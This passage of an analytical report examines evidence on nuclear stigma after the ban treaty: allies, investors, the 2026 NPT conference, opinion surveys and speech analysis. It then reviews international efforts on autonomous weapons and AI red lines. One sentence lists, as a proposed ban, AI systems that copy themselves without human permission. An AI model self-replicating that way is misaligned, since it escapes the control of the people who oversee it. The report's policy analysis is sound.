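Most allies have moved closer to nuclear weapons. North Macedonia, Finland and Sweden, three of today's 33 umbrella states, joined NATO after 2017. In the Monitor's assessment, umbrella states have participated more in nuclear strike exercises and in conventional support for nuclear operations since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. According to MeteoWeb, by March 2025 European NATO members were discussing whether to accept a French offer of nuclear protection or even build their own weapons.

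The number of countries hosting another state's nuclear weapons has also increased. In 2017 there were five, all in NATO. The Monitor now lists seven, having added Belarus and the United Kingdom, which has its own weapons and is thought to host American ones too.

Among the host countries, Germany came closest to testing the stigma theory. In 2020 Rolf Mützenich, the leader of the Social Democrats in parliament, called for the removal of American nuclear weapons, and his party then led the government that took office in December 2021. But the invasion of Ukraine persuaded that government to keep the weapons. In March 2022, less than three weeks after the invasion, it decided to buy American F-35 aircraft that can carry the bombs, which committed Germany to the nuclear role for decades.

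Australia is the best example of an ally moving the other way. It voted against the annual UN resolution on the treaty until 2022, when a new Labor government began to abstain. Under pressure from its members and from ICAN, Labor had promised in opposition to sign the treaty, so the campaign probably deserves some credit for the change. But Australia has not signed, and the Monitor classes it as a clear supporter of nuclear armament despite its abstentions. It observed the treaty's first three meetings, but Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) lists it among the countries absent from the review conference.

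Nuclear doctrine has also changed in ways that the treaty's supporters did not want. In March 2021, two months after the treaty entered into force, Britain raised its warhead ceiling from 225 to 260, having previously planned to lower it to 180. Russia widened the conditions for nuclear use in a new doctrine in November 2024. Both governments cited their adversaries' actions as reasons.

Nuclear-armed states have shown some restraint. The Monitor found no nuclear test explosions in 2025 and no statement that qualified under the treaty as a threat to use nuclear weapons, although there was plenty of aggressive talk. But only North Korea has tested a nuclear weapon since 1998, and no nuclear-armed state is known to have cited the ban treaty as a reason for holding back.

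### Investors

Finance offers the best evidence that stigma had an effect, at least until the early 2020s. In 2016, PAX counted 18 financial institutions with a complete policy against investing in nuclear weapons companies. The number rose to 36 in 2019 and 59 by January 2022, when PAX published *Rejecting Risk* with ICAN. Another 42 institutions had policies with gaps, bringing the total to 101. The following year's count was 109.

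This growth coincided with the campaign for the treaty and its entry into force, and the Belgian bank KBC had cited the treaty explicitly. But ethical investment was also expanding generally in those years. PAX also does not claim to find every policy, so part of the increase may come from more searching.

In *At Great Cost* (2025), PAX and ICAN reported that 260 financial institutions still had substantial dealings with 24 companies involved in making nuclear weapons. The institutions held about $514 billion in the companies' shares and bonds, and provided about $270 billion in loans and underwriting between January 2022 and August 2024. These amounts cover whole companies, some of which mostly make airliners or electronics, so only a fraction of the money pays for nuclear weapons.

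The same campaigners had listed 338 investors in 2021, so the number fell by almost a quarter. But the list includes shareholders only if they own at least half a per cent of a company's shares or bonds, so a fund can drop off it by selling a few shares and keeping the rest. The figures also cannot show whether the decline lasted through European rearmament, most of which came after August 2024.

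Some investors have since loosened their rules. In March 2025 Allianz Global Investors, a large German fund manager, announced plans to let many of its sustainable funds invest in companies involved in nuclear weapons within the framework of the NPT. The company chose the NPT's standards over the ban treaty's, which made the arsenals of the five nuclear-weapon states acceptable again.

The European Commission took a similar line that June. It proposed requiring EU climate benchmarks, which guide many sustainable funds, to exclude only weapons banned by treaties that most EU countries have joined. That covers landmines, cluster munitions, and chemical and biological weapons, but not nuclear weapons, because Austria, Ireland and Malta are the only EU members in the ban treaty. For financial regulation, at least, it matters which states have joined as well as how many.

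Norway's state pension fund is the largest investor to have excluded nuclear weapons companies. In November 2025 the Norwegian parliament suspended new ethical exclusions while a committee reviewed the fund's rules, but left existing exclusions in force. It acted mainly out of concern that the fund might have to sell its shares in large American technology companies. Norwegian politicians had also begun to ask why the fund could not invest in companies from which Norway buys weapons.

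Several of the investors' decisions fit the same explanation as the withdrawals from the mine treaty. Investors adopted exclusions while they cost little, and some reconsidered when defence shares rose and European governments asked for help with rearmament. It is not yet clear how many will follow Allianz.

### The failed NPT conference of May 2026

Critics who say the ban has damaged the NPT could look for evidence in the review conference that ended on 22 May 2026. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, prepared four drafts of a final document but did not submit the last one for adoption. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) describes how the text changed from the first draft to the fourth.

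| Subject | In the fourth draft |
|---|---|
| The duty under Article VI to negotiate on disarmament | Kept |
| The ban treaty | Still mentioned |
| Humanitarian consequences of nuclear war | Kept, but weaker or shorter |
| The urgency of disarmament | Removed or weakened |
| The principle that a permanent NPT does not mean permanent possession | Removed or weakened |
| Criticism of growing and modernised arsenals | Removed or weakened |
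| No first use, and a successor to New START | Removed or weakened |
| Legally binding promises not to attack states without nuclear weapons | Removed or weakened |
| Concern about nuclear sharing and extended deterrence | Removed |
| Human control over nuclear weapons | Removed |

The American delegate said his government had been prepared to accept the fourth draft, which still mentioned the ban treaty, and blamed Iran for the failure. The Iranian delegate condemned the American and Israeli attacks on his country and accused the Western nuclear powers of breaking their own obligations. The United Nations account also says that the last efforts to reach agreement failed because of divisions over Iran, though Geo News reported the next day that the exact cause was not yet known.

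This record does not support the charge against the ban. The dispute that ended the talks, like those in 2015 and 2022, was not about the ban. Viet, who led the attempt to reach agreement in 2026, represents Vietnam, which belongs to both treaties. Six months later he was urging more countries to join the ban, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference*.

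Six countries that have not joined the ban treaty also put pressure on the NPT's central promise, that countries without nuclear weapons will not acquire them. The Monitor reports growing discussion of national nuclear weapons in Germany, Japan, Poland and South Korea, and lists Iran and Saudi Arabia as states of concern.

The fate of the draft is harder to reconcile with the theory that the treaty has changed who may speak about nuclear weapons. Nearly all the treaty's parties belong to the NPT and could attend the conference. Yet the drafts lost much of the disarmament language they would have wanted, and the conference failed to adopt even the diluted text. Their majority had won them a treaty and a scientific panel in the General Assembly, but under the NPT's consensus rule they could not keep even a sentence about the urgency of disarmament. If they had gained influence over the nuclear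 powers, and not just the confidence to act without them, the conference is one of the first places where that influence should have appeared.

### The review conference and help for victims

The ban treaty's members were due to adopt a political declaration on 4 December 2026, the last day of their own review conference. According to Bích Hồng, Mabhongo told reporters the day before that the declaration would reaffirm the members' focus on humanitarian consequences and cover help for victims of nuclear tests, the role of scientists and nuclear risks linked to artificial intelligence. The members intended their final document as a plan for the next five years.

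They also had to assess the 50 actions they agreed in Vienna in 2022. Verification was among the subjects still under discussion, according to 川崎 (2026), in *核兵器禁止条約の第1回再検討会議が開かれます*, a newsletter by the Japanese campaigner Akira Kawasaki. More than four years after their first meeting, the members were still debating which body would check that a nuclear power had disarmed and what technology it would use. The delay has done little practical harm so far because no nuclear power is preparing to join.

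Helping victims is more urgent, and the treaty's members can make some progress on it without the nuclear powers' consent. The main proposal is an international trust fund to pay for care and for cleaning up contaminated land. *Steps Towards a Voluntary Trust Fund for the Treaty on the Prohibition* (Khotcholava, 2026), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, examines how to put such a fund into operation. Contributions would be voluntary, so no member would owe a fixed amount.

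The members were still discussing whether to create the fund on the second-to-last day of the conference. Even if they agreed, they would need some months to settle its rules, UN officials said in *유엔 군축 고위대표 “북한 추가 핵실험 배제 못 해”…CTBT 비준·NPT 복귀 촉구*, a report for Voice of America's Korean service. The members had not decided who would be eligible. One unresolved case was Korean survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki who live in South Korea, which is outside the treaty. If the fund helped them, aid would be based on need, while limiting it to members would give affected countries a reason to join.

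Some nuclear powers have meanwhile expanded help for victims under their own laws. In July 2025 the US Congress expanded its compensation scheme for people harmed by radiation from nuclear testing and uranium mining, and for the first time included people in New Mexico exposed to the first nuclear test. The scheme has paid out more than $2.5 billion since 1990. According to ICAN, the French National Assembly voted during the week of the review conference to expand support for survivors of French tests in Algeria and Polynesia. Survivors and their representatives had campaigned at home for both changes for years, and the humanitarian initiative may have helped them by drawing attention to test victims. Neither government accepts any duty under the ban treaty, but people harmed by nuclear testing have so far received far more money from the American scheme than through the treaty.

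## Surveys, experiments and analyses of speeches

If stigma changes nuclear policy in a democracy, voters should turn against the weapons before their government does. Researchers can look for this shift in opinion without waiting for a nuclear power to disarm. They have surveyed people in Japan, the United States and Europe, and used a computer model to analyse speeches at the ban treaty's meetings. They found wide support for the treaty in several countries, but outside Japan much of it was conditional or easily weakened, and European opinion became more favourable to nuclear weapons after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

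### Arguments against the treaty in Japan

Baron, Gibbons and Herzog (2020), in *Japanese Public Opinion, Political Persuasion, and the Treaty*, surveyed 1,333 people online in August 2019, with quotas for age, gender and prefecture. Everyone first read a paragraph explaining the treaty and its aims. The researchers then divided them at random into five groups. One group of 260 people went straight to the question of whether Japan should join, and each of the others first read one message against joining:

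- **Security:** the treaty might undermine the American nuclear umbrella.
- **Institutions:** the treaty is weak and cannot effectively verify disarmament.
- **Norms:** the treaty might damage the NPT.
- **Social pressure:** 74 per cent of people who had answered other questions in a similar way opposed the treaty. (The researchers invented this figure and told respondents so afterwards.)

In the group that read no message, 75 per cent wanted Japan to join, 17.7 per cent did not, and 7.3 per cent were undecided. Support in the other four groups was between 72 and 75 per cent, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Among supporters of the governing Liberal Democratic Party who read no message, 72 per cent wanted Japan to join.

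Baron and colleagues conclude that the Japanese government cannot turn the public against the treaty with arguments or social pressure. This conclusion is stronger than their data support. With about 265 people in each group, a difference of less than about seven points would not have been statistically significant, and reading one paragraph is a weak substitute for a long government campaign. They began the survey on 9 August, the anniversary of the bombing of Nagasaki, when support for a ban may be unusually high. But the experiment was large enough to detect a shift like the one they found in the United States.

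### The same messages in the United States

*Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty* (Herzog, Baron and Gibbons, 2022) reports a parallel experiment with about 1,200 Americans. In *A Comment on Herzog, Baron, and Gibbons (2022)*, Daarstad, Park and Balogh (2023) reran the analysis on the original data, found no serious errors, and added separate results for men and women. The overall starting figure in the table assumes equal numbers of men and women.

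| Message | All | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (share in favour of joining) | about 65% | 57.9% | 72.3% |
| Security (change in points) | −17.0 | −7.5 | −27.6 |
| Institutions | −19.1 | −17.1 | −21.9 |
| Norms | −8.4 | +2.9 | −20.0 |
| Social pressure | −10.4 | −4.2 | −17.6 |

Slightly fewer than half of the Americans who read the security or institutional argument still wanted to join the treaty. The effect of the norms argument is borderline, since its margin of error just reaches zero. Daarstad and colleagues think the norms argument made men more favourable to the treaty, but a rise of 2.9 points in so small a group could easily be chance.

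Herzog and colleagues also found that the messages had little effect on people's existing opposition to nuclear weapons. An American could therefore still oppose the weapons but decide that this treaty was a poor way to get rid of them. This matters for the stigma theory because asking people whether their country should join the treaty measures their opinion of the treaty, which may differ from their opinion of nuclear weapons.

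Familiarity most likely explains the contrast with Japan. Many Americans were probably hearing about the treaty for the first time, whereas Japanese people have heard from survivors of the bombings all their lives. Neither experiment included replies from the treaty's supporters, and neither can show how long the American shift lasted.

### Conditions for joining in the Netherlands

A simple question about joining the treaty also doesn't capture the conditions people might attach. In September 2020 the polling company Kieskompas asked 1,603 Dutch adults how much they agreed with five statements about joining. It weighted the answers to match the population, and the margin of error was up to 5.1 points.

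| The Netherlands should join... | Agreed |
|---|---|
| only if all the nuclear-weapon states join | 59% |
| only together with other European NATO allies | 49% |
| whatever its allies do | 48% |
| never | 13% |

A large majority rejected the fifth option, which was to join only together with the United States. Respondents could agree with more than one statement. Many evidently had no settled view, since at least 7 per cent must have agreed both that the country should wait for all the nuclear-weapon states and that it should join regardless.

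From these answers, a campaigner could accurately report that 87 per cent of the Dutch do not rule out joining, and a defence minister that 52 per cent oppose joining alone. But much of the support would not lead to membership, because no government expects the most popular condition to be met soon. Support for joining regardless was highest among people aged 30 or under, at 59 per cent, while 67 per cent of those who voted for the governing parties opposed it.

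### Who asks, and how

Campaign groups often hire the same kind of polling company as academics, so their samples are not necessarily worse. The main difference is that campaigns choose questions and figures that help their case. Campaign polls in the Netherlands found clear majorities for joining the treaty, but mostly without asking about conditions. ICAN's *Japanese government pressed on TPNW* sums up several Japanese polls by giving the highest result, 72 per cent.

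Academics more often test counter-arguments and publish their data, which allowed Daarstad and colleagues to check the American results. But the wording of their surveys can also favour one side. Baron and colleagues described the treaty's objectives just before asking about it, which may have raised support.

Results from Japan vary with the wording of the question and with who answers it.

| Survey | Date | Who answered | For joining |
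|---|---|---|---|
| Baron and colleagues, no message | August 2019 | 260 members of the public | 75% |
| NHK, the public broadcaster | 2019 | The public | 65.9% |
| Public poll cited by APLN | Summer 2021 | The public | 71% |
| Survey of parliament cited by APLN | 2021 | Members of parliament | 28% |
| Nihon Hidankyo, the survivors' organisation | 2021 | The 30% of members of parliament who replied | Nearly 80% |
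| ROLES, a University of Tokyo research group | February 2025 | 2,000 members of the public | About 51% |

*Grappling with the TPNW*, from APLN, a network of Asia-Pacific policy experts, reports that 27 per cent of the public opposed joining in 2021. Another 71 per cent were in favour, so almost everyone took a side. The ROLES survey offered a neutral answer, and 984 of its 2,000 respondents either chose it or disagreed with joining. Some of the gap between 71 and 51 per cent support therefore probably comes from people who had no firm opinion and this time could say so. We can't safely conclude that support fell by 20 points.

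The two surveys of parliament are consistent, although they seem to contradict each other. Most of the members who answered Nihon Hidankyo's survey belonged to opposition parties, according to the journalist Higuchi (2021). The 175 members who supported the treaty were 25 per cent of the whole parliament, close to the 28 per cent in APLN's survey.

### Opinion since the invasion of Ukraine

*Hawks in the making* (2023) provides the best evidence of how Russia's invasion of Ukraine changed opinion, because it surveyed the same people in Germany and the Netherlands in September 2020 and June 2022. After the invasion, respondents viewed nuclear deterrence more favourably and were more willing to see nuclear weapons used, and far fewer wanted the American weapons withdrawn.

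Public polls in Germany show a similar change. Horovitz and Onderco (2023), in *How Germans Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Bomb*, report that 85 per cent of Germans wanted the American weapons withdrawn in 2016, while more than half wanted them to stay in 2022. The 2016 poll was conducted for the German branch of IPPNW, which campaigns for a ban. The 2022 poll was conducted for a television programme and used different wording. The size of the change is therefore uncertain, but given the repeated interviews, it is hard to dismiss the change as an effect of wording.

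Horovitz and Onderco argue that few German politicians or officials were willing to defend nuclear weapons in public before 2022, so critics dominated the debate. If so, German opposition had the same weakness as American support for the treaty, because many people had never had to answer the opposing arguments. The invasion gave them a reason to reconsider, but the government began to argue for deterrence at about the same time, and the surveys cannot separate the two influences.

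Euronews' *Where do Western Europeans stand on nuclear weapons* (2025) reports an April 2025 YouGov survey of more than 9,400 people in seven European countries, which found continuing reluctance to develop national nuclear arsenals. More than half of Swedes were opposed. This reluctance is poor evidence of stigma, because someone who does not want a Swedish bomb may still want an American one nearby.

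These results count against the stigma theory, because the Netherlands and Germany both had strong campaigns and public opinion there still became more favourable to nuclear weapons. The shift might have been larger without campaigning, as might the growth in arsenals. Support for the treaty may also have lasted better than opposition to the weapons, as it seems to have in Japan.

### Why majorities have not changed policy

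Before 2022, most Germans and most Dutch people wanted American nuclear weapons removed from their countries, but their governments kept them. In *Europe's Nuclear Umbrella*, a study of the five European countries that host the weapons, Onderco (2025) attributes this mainly to how little the issue matters to voters. Few choose a party because of it, so ministers, officials and defence experts largely make the decision.

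Onderco borrows the political scientist Peter Mair's distinction between responsiveness, or following what voters currently want, and responsibility, or looking after the country's long-term needs and keeping its commitments to others. Policy elites tend to put responsibility first. They believe that sending the weapons home would damage the alliance and weaken its protection, consequences that survey respondents do not have to weigh. When public pressure grows, they make a symbolic gesture, such as observing a meeting of the ban treaty, but keep the policy. Attendance fits this account, since umbrella states largely stopped observing after European opinion had turned.

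Critics call this undemocratic. Onderco replies that democracies routinely leave some decisions to experts, as they leave interest rates to central banks. The comparison is not entirely convincing. A central bank announces its interest rate, but the Dutch government does not officially confirm that it hosts nuclear weapons, and voters can hardly make an issue important if their government will not discuss the basic facts.

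Onderco developed this theory for Europe, and it explains Japan less easily. The treaty gets attention there every August, yet the government has not taken even the symbolic step of observing the treaty's meetings. The treaty's low importance at elections can still explain part of this, since most supporters of the Liberal Democratic Party favoured the treaty and supported the party anyway. Offending Washington is also riskier for a country with three nuclear-armed neighbours. *Why did the Japanese Antinuclear Movement Fail to Contribute to the Treaty* (2023) adds that the movement split during the Cold War, when its humanitarian appeal to a wide public clashed with some activists' anti-American aims.

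### Turning speeches into positions

Speeches at the ban treaty's meetings are evidence of how governments, including those that have not joined, talk about nuclear weapons. Michal Onderco and Valerio Vignoli analysed them with Wordfish, a program that places speakers on a line according to how often they use particular words. They published their first results through the European Leadership Network in 2022, soon after the Vienna meeting.

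Wordfish models the expected number of times a speaker uses a word as exp(*a* + *w* + *b* × *x*), where *a* adjusts for the length of the speech, *w* adjusts for how common the word is, and *x* is the speaker's position on the line. The term *b* measures how strongly use of the word depends on that position.

Suppose a speaker in the middle (*x* = 0) is expected to use "Russia" and "planet" twice each, and *b* is 1 for "Russia" and −1 for "planet". A speaker at *x* = 1 would then be expected to use "Russia" about 5.4 times and "planet" about 0.7 times. At *x* = −1 the numbers would be reversed. A word such as "treaty", which everyone uses at a similar rate, has a *b* close to zero and is almost no use for estimating a speaker's position.

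The program starts with only the word counts and adjusts all the unknown values until the predicted counts match the real ones as closely as possible. The researchers then look at the words with the highest and lowest *b* to decide what the line represents.

### Divisions among the treaty's supporters

In *Four years later, member countries are still divided*, Onderco and Vignoli (2025) applied the method to 184 speeches from the 2022, 2023 and 2025 meetings. They call one end of the line "progressive" because speakers there treat disarmament mainly as a humanitarian matter, and the other "conservative" because speakers there pay more attention to security.

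In the first two meetings, five observers (Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland) were at the conservative end, and four members (Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and Thailand) were close to them. Venezuela, Nicaragua and Cuba were at the other end, with South Africa and Kazakhstan near the middle. Some members therefore spoke more like NATO governments than like other members.

Speakers differed more in their use of "Russia" than of any other word. Germany accounted for 23 of its 70 uses in 2022 and 2023 and Norway for 10, while most African and Latin American states did not mention Russia. Onderco and Vignoli infer that the treaty's members remain divided over the war in Ukraine and unable to condemn Russia. But Germany and Norway, which both stayed away in 2025, are not members, so some of this division was between members and observers.

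On average, speakers moved towards the conservative end between 2022 and 2025, although most were further in that direction in 2023. "Verification" became a more widely shared word, as did "planet", which had been typical of the humanitarian end. The average is weak evidence of a trend, because the shift between the first two meetings was not statistically significant.

Acheson (2025), in *Nuclear Ban Daily, Vol. 5, No. 3*, describes the 2025 meeting very differently, as a "unified rejection" of nuclear weapons and deterrence. The two accounts are compatible, because the members did agree on a declaration against deterrence, and Wordfish spreads speakers along a line even when they disagree about little. It can rank Austria and Cuba, but the distance between them has no meaning outside the model.

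Counting words can also mislead. Germany used "remediation", meaning cleaning up contaminated land, as often in 2023 as all the African and Latin American states combined did across both meetings. The program therefore placed the word at the security end, although helping victims is central to the humanitarian case.

### The influence of nuclear-weapon-free zones

Onderco and Vignoli's second analysis, *Regional socialization and disarmament preferences*, tests whether belonging to a regional nuclear-weapon-free zone affects how governments speak. The idea is that officials who work together for years come to see a problem in similar ways, especially if the zone has its own permanent organisation. Latin America's zone has had one for decades, and Africa's has a commission that oversees its treaty.

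The test uses only the 2022 speeches and, after exclusions for missing data, fewer than 50 states. It accounts for each state's wealth, military spending, level of democracy, involvement in internal conflict and voting agreement with the United States. Members of nuclear-weapon-free zones spoke in more humanitarian terms than other states. In separate tests of each zone, this held for Latin America and, less strongly, for Africa, but not for South-East Asia or the South Pacific. Central Asia, represented only by Kazakhstan, leaned slightly the other way.

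The Latin American result is partly circular. "Latin America" and "Tlatelolco", the name of the region's treaty, are among the words that most strongly shift a speaker's position towards the humanitarian end, so a Latin American diplomat who mentions the treaty moves that way whatever else the speech contains. The African result has less of this problem, but a shared history of colonial rule and nuclear testing could explain it just as well as the zone does. These habits of speech probably owe more to regional history than to the ban treaty, which had been in force for only 17 months.

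### Measuring shame

To study stigma, researchers would need to ask people whether they are ashamed of their country's nuclear weapons, or of relying on an ally's. The Japanese and American experiments instead measured opinion on joining a treaty. They also cannot show how the treaty itself affects opinion, because every respondent read about it before answering. To measure that effect, researchers would have to tell a random half of their sample about the treaty and then ask everyone about nuclear weapons.

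Speeches at the treaty's meetings have a similar limit. The nuclear powers don't attend, so the analysis includes no speeches by the governments that campaigners most want to shame. Debates in the British or French parliament would be a better source, particularly if ministers began to avoid arguments for nuclear weapons that they once made openly.

Some evidence suggests that leaders would respond if public opinion changed. *Atomic Responsiveness* (Smetana, Sukin and colleagues, 2025) found that public opinion can make elites either more or less willing to use nuclear weapons, though it matters less when they are considering retaliation. In an experiment in Russia, described in Peace Research Center Prague's *New Publication*, public support for using nuclear weapons against NATO stayed stable after the invasion, despite the government's threats. Opinion is harder to interpret in an autocracy,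 and some Russians may have hidden their views in wartime. Both studies concern the use of nuclear weapons, and a person can be horrified by their use and still be proud that their country has them.

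## What non-developing states have done about AI red lines

States with no frontier AI company have gone furthest on autonomous weapons. Like the nuclear ban's supporters, they spent years in a forum where any one country could block them. They then turned to the UN General Assembly, but so far they have not used it to negotiate a treaty. They have done much less about general-purpose AI, such as chatbots and software agents that can do many kinds of tasks.

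### Autonomous weapons in a consensus forum

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines autonomous weapons as those that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention, such as a drone that chooses and attacks a vehicle by itself (*A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, 2026). Governments have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and other arms.

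The CCW has 128 parties and decides by consensus. Its members last agreed to restrict a weapon in 1996, when they tightened the rules on mines. A 2003 protocol deals only with clearing unexploded munitions.

In 2019 the members endorsed principles on autonomous weapons, including human responsibility for their use. They made no further progress at the December 2021 review conference. *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*, an article in the German magazine Stern, reports that Russia, the United States and others resisted binding limits, and that the conference sent the issue back to a group of government experts. The American delegation said it preferred a non-binding text. Switzerland, also speaking for Germany, complained that some countries were abusing the consensus rule.

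In 2023 the members gave the experts a new task, to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). "Instrument" is deliberately vague and covers both a treaty and a political declaration. The experts worked from a draft that their Dutch chair kept revising. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of this draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition of campaign groups. By the end of the March 2026 session the number had risen to more than 70, after a group of African states joined, the women's peace organisation WILPF reported. But only 66 of them belonged to the CCW (Stop Killer Robots, 2026), which is barely half of its parties and far short of consensus.

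The experts adopted their final report on 4 September 2026. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described the agreed text as a definition of the weapons and a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The news agency RBC-Ukraine reported that American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the draft and removed a requirement for a human to check targets identified by AI before a strike. Supporters of strict rules accepted this to get agreement, though many of them considered such human control the main purpose of any new rule.

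### Three votes in the General Assembly

Austria took the issue to the General Assembly in 2023, while the Geneva talks continued. The Assembly has since adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons every year, asking for a little more each time. The table shows the votes in the full Assembly.

| Date | For | Against | Abstaining | States against | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia | A UN report on states' views |
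| 2 December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia | Talks in New York open to all states |
| 1 December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | Finish the elements "with a view to future negotiations" |

The 2024 figures come from the United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain*, and the 2025 figures come from its *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. In October 2026 the First Committee approved another resolution. The Red Cross counted 163 states supporting its call to negotiate an instrument, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

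The United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* records that Russia objected from the beginning that the resolutions would undermine the CCW. The nuclear powers had used much the same argument to defend the Conference on Disarmament. Russia had some reason for concern, because the New York talks were open to more than 60 UN members that do not belong to the CCW and have no vote in Geneva.

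The United States voted for the 2023 and 2024 resolutions but against the 2025 one. The 2025 resolution's mention of future negotiations may have contributed, but the new Trump administration was also hostile to UN work on AI in general.

China abstained in all three votes. India voted against in 2023, abstained in 2024 and did neither in 2025. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) lists Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Romania and Ukraine among the states that abstained in 2024. None of them abstained in 2025, although the three Baltic states were leaving the landmine treaty that year. Among NATO members, only the United States voted against in 2025, and only Poland and Türkiye abstained, whereas nearly all of NATO had voted with the United States on the nuclear ban in 2016.

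A large majority supported the resolutions, but these asked for reports, consultations and progress in Geneva, which commit a government to very little. Governments' demands in November 2026, when a treaty was actually under discussion, are a better sign of whether they support one.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Before the CCW's review conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on binding rules. RBC-Ukraine reported that they wanted a finished treaty within a year. Austria, Brazil, Ireland and Mexico had also sponsored the 2016 resolution that opened the nuclear ban negotiations.

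Campaigners and international officials had asked for stronger and earlier action. In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the Red Cross, Mirjana Spoljaric, called for a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. Computer Weekly reported their argument that "clear international red lines" would benefit all states. The Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot predict and on those that target people directly, with restrictions on the rest. States never collectively agreed to these positions, although several governments have adopted parts of them.

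The conference ended early on 21 November. Its members agreed to spend two more years "elaborating" an instrument by consensus, and the experts are to recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible, Anews reported. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate", according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. The change from formulating elements to elaborating an instrument is progress, but only a small step after more than a decade of talks.

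Accounts of who was responsible differ in emphasis. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters, lists the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding rules and counts around 100 supporters. The Guardian's account, relayed in Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, puts most of the blame on Russia. Diplomats told the newspaper that the Russian delegation had stalled from the first day and acted in bad faith, while the Americans had sought a text everybody could accept. But the United States had suggested taking five years to agree on a mandate. Bonnie Docherty, a lawyer for Human Rights Watch, dismissed that suggestion, pointing out that states can conclude an entire treaty in 15 months.

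American allies were more divided than their votes in New York had suggested. The Guardian reported that Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye opposed a new binding law and preferred a voluntary agreement, but also that European and NATO countries in general were willing to support a new protocol, as were China and Iran. Perhaps some governments did not want to push for a treaty but would accept one if everyone else did. Either way, at least three European governments that had not opposed the Assembly's resolution the year before were unwilling to accept a binding law in Geneva.

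On the last day, the Egyptian delegation shouted at the conference president because several countries outside the CCW had been shut out of the negotiations. A country that might be attacked with these weapons could therefore have no chance to speak and no vote.

The 163 votes in the First Committee are 40 more than the 2016 resolution to open nuclear ban negotiations received there, so supporters of a new treaty could very probably win a vote to negotiate in New York. They have so far chosen not to seek one. Negotiations there would be quicker and produce a stricter treaty, but Russia and the United States might ignore it, and some of the allies who vote for general resolutions would probably drop out. The 2026 mandate gives the more cautious governments a reason to wait until 2028.

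### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The Global Call for AI Red Lines came from outside government. The journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize winner, announced it at the General Assembly on 22 September 2025. It had been signed by more than 70 organisations and more than 200 prominent people, including other Nobel laureates, AI researchers and former heads of state. They asked governments to agree on international red lines for AI by the end of 2026, with effective means of enforcing them.

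The Call's organisers suggested examples of red lines, such as bans on giving AI control of nuclear weapons and on systems that copy themselves without human permission, but left governments to choose the final list. Leaving the list open made the Call easier to sign, as similar vagueness had helped Austria's Humanitarian Pledge. But unlike the pledge, in which governments made promises, the Call was only a request that no state had to act on.

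By early December 2026 governments had not reached the agreement the Call asked for, and no negotiations under way could produce one by the deadline. The talks on autonomous weapons cover one of the red lines suggested as examples, but the Geneva mandate runs to 2028. Judging the Call only by its deadline would be unfair, because no one has ever negotiated an enforceable treaty on a subject this broad in 15 months. Docherty's figure applies to a treaty on one type of weapon, after years of preparatory work. But the Call also had little success with its more modest aim of getting a government or group of governments to take up the idea and begin negotiations.

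### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

On 26 August 2025, the UN General Assembly also created two bodies for AI outside the military field, without a vote. An advisory group appointed by Guterres had proposed both in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). Governments accepted the idea in the Global Digital Compact in September 2024, and Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations on the details.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity and publish an annual assessment of AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments, companies, researchers and campaigners. The Assembly scheduled the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

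Neither the panel nor the Dialogue may set thresholds or red lines. The resolution that created the panel requires its reports to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the scientists may describe a danger but not tell governments what to forbid. The chairs of the Dialogue summarise the discussion, but their summary does not bind any country. Both limits helped the resolution pass by consensus.

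The United States nevertheless broke the consensus when the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026. The Associated Press reported a vote of 117 to 2, with Paraguay also against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. China voted in favour, as it had for the UN's study of nuclear war, so it seems fairly comfortable with scientific panels that cannot bind it.

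The panel could still help states without AI companies of their own. Most of them cannot test a frontier model and must rely on what its developer publishes. If the panel found that models had reached a dangerous level of ability, a small country could cite that finding without trusting a company or a rival power. But the panel has no right to examine unreleased models, so its scientists also depend on what developers are willing to share.

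### Red lines that states have written themselves

Latin American and Caribbean states have asked for binding limits on autonomous weapons. In February 2023 more than 30 Latin American countries endorsed the Belén Communiqué, which calls for "prohibitions and regulations with regard to autonomy in weapons systems". They committed to promoting negotiations and left the exact limits to be settled in those talks. That September, 15 Caribbean states made a declaration on the human impact of these weapons, according to Human Rights Watch's *Protect Humanity from Killer Robots* (2023).

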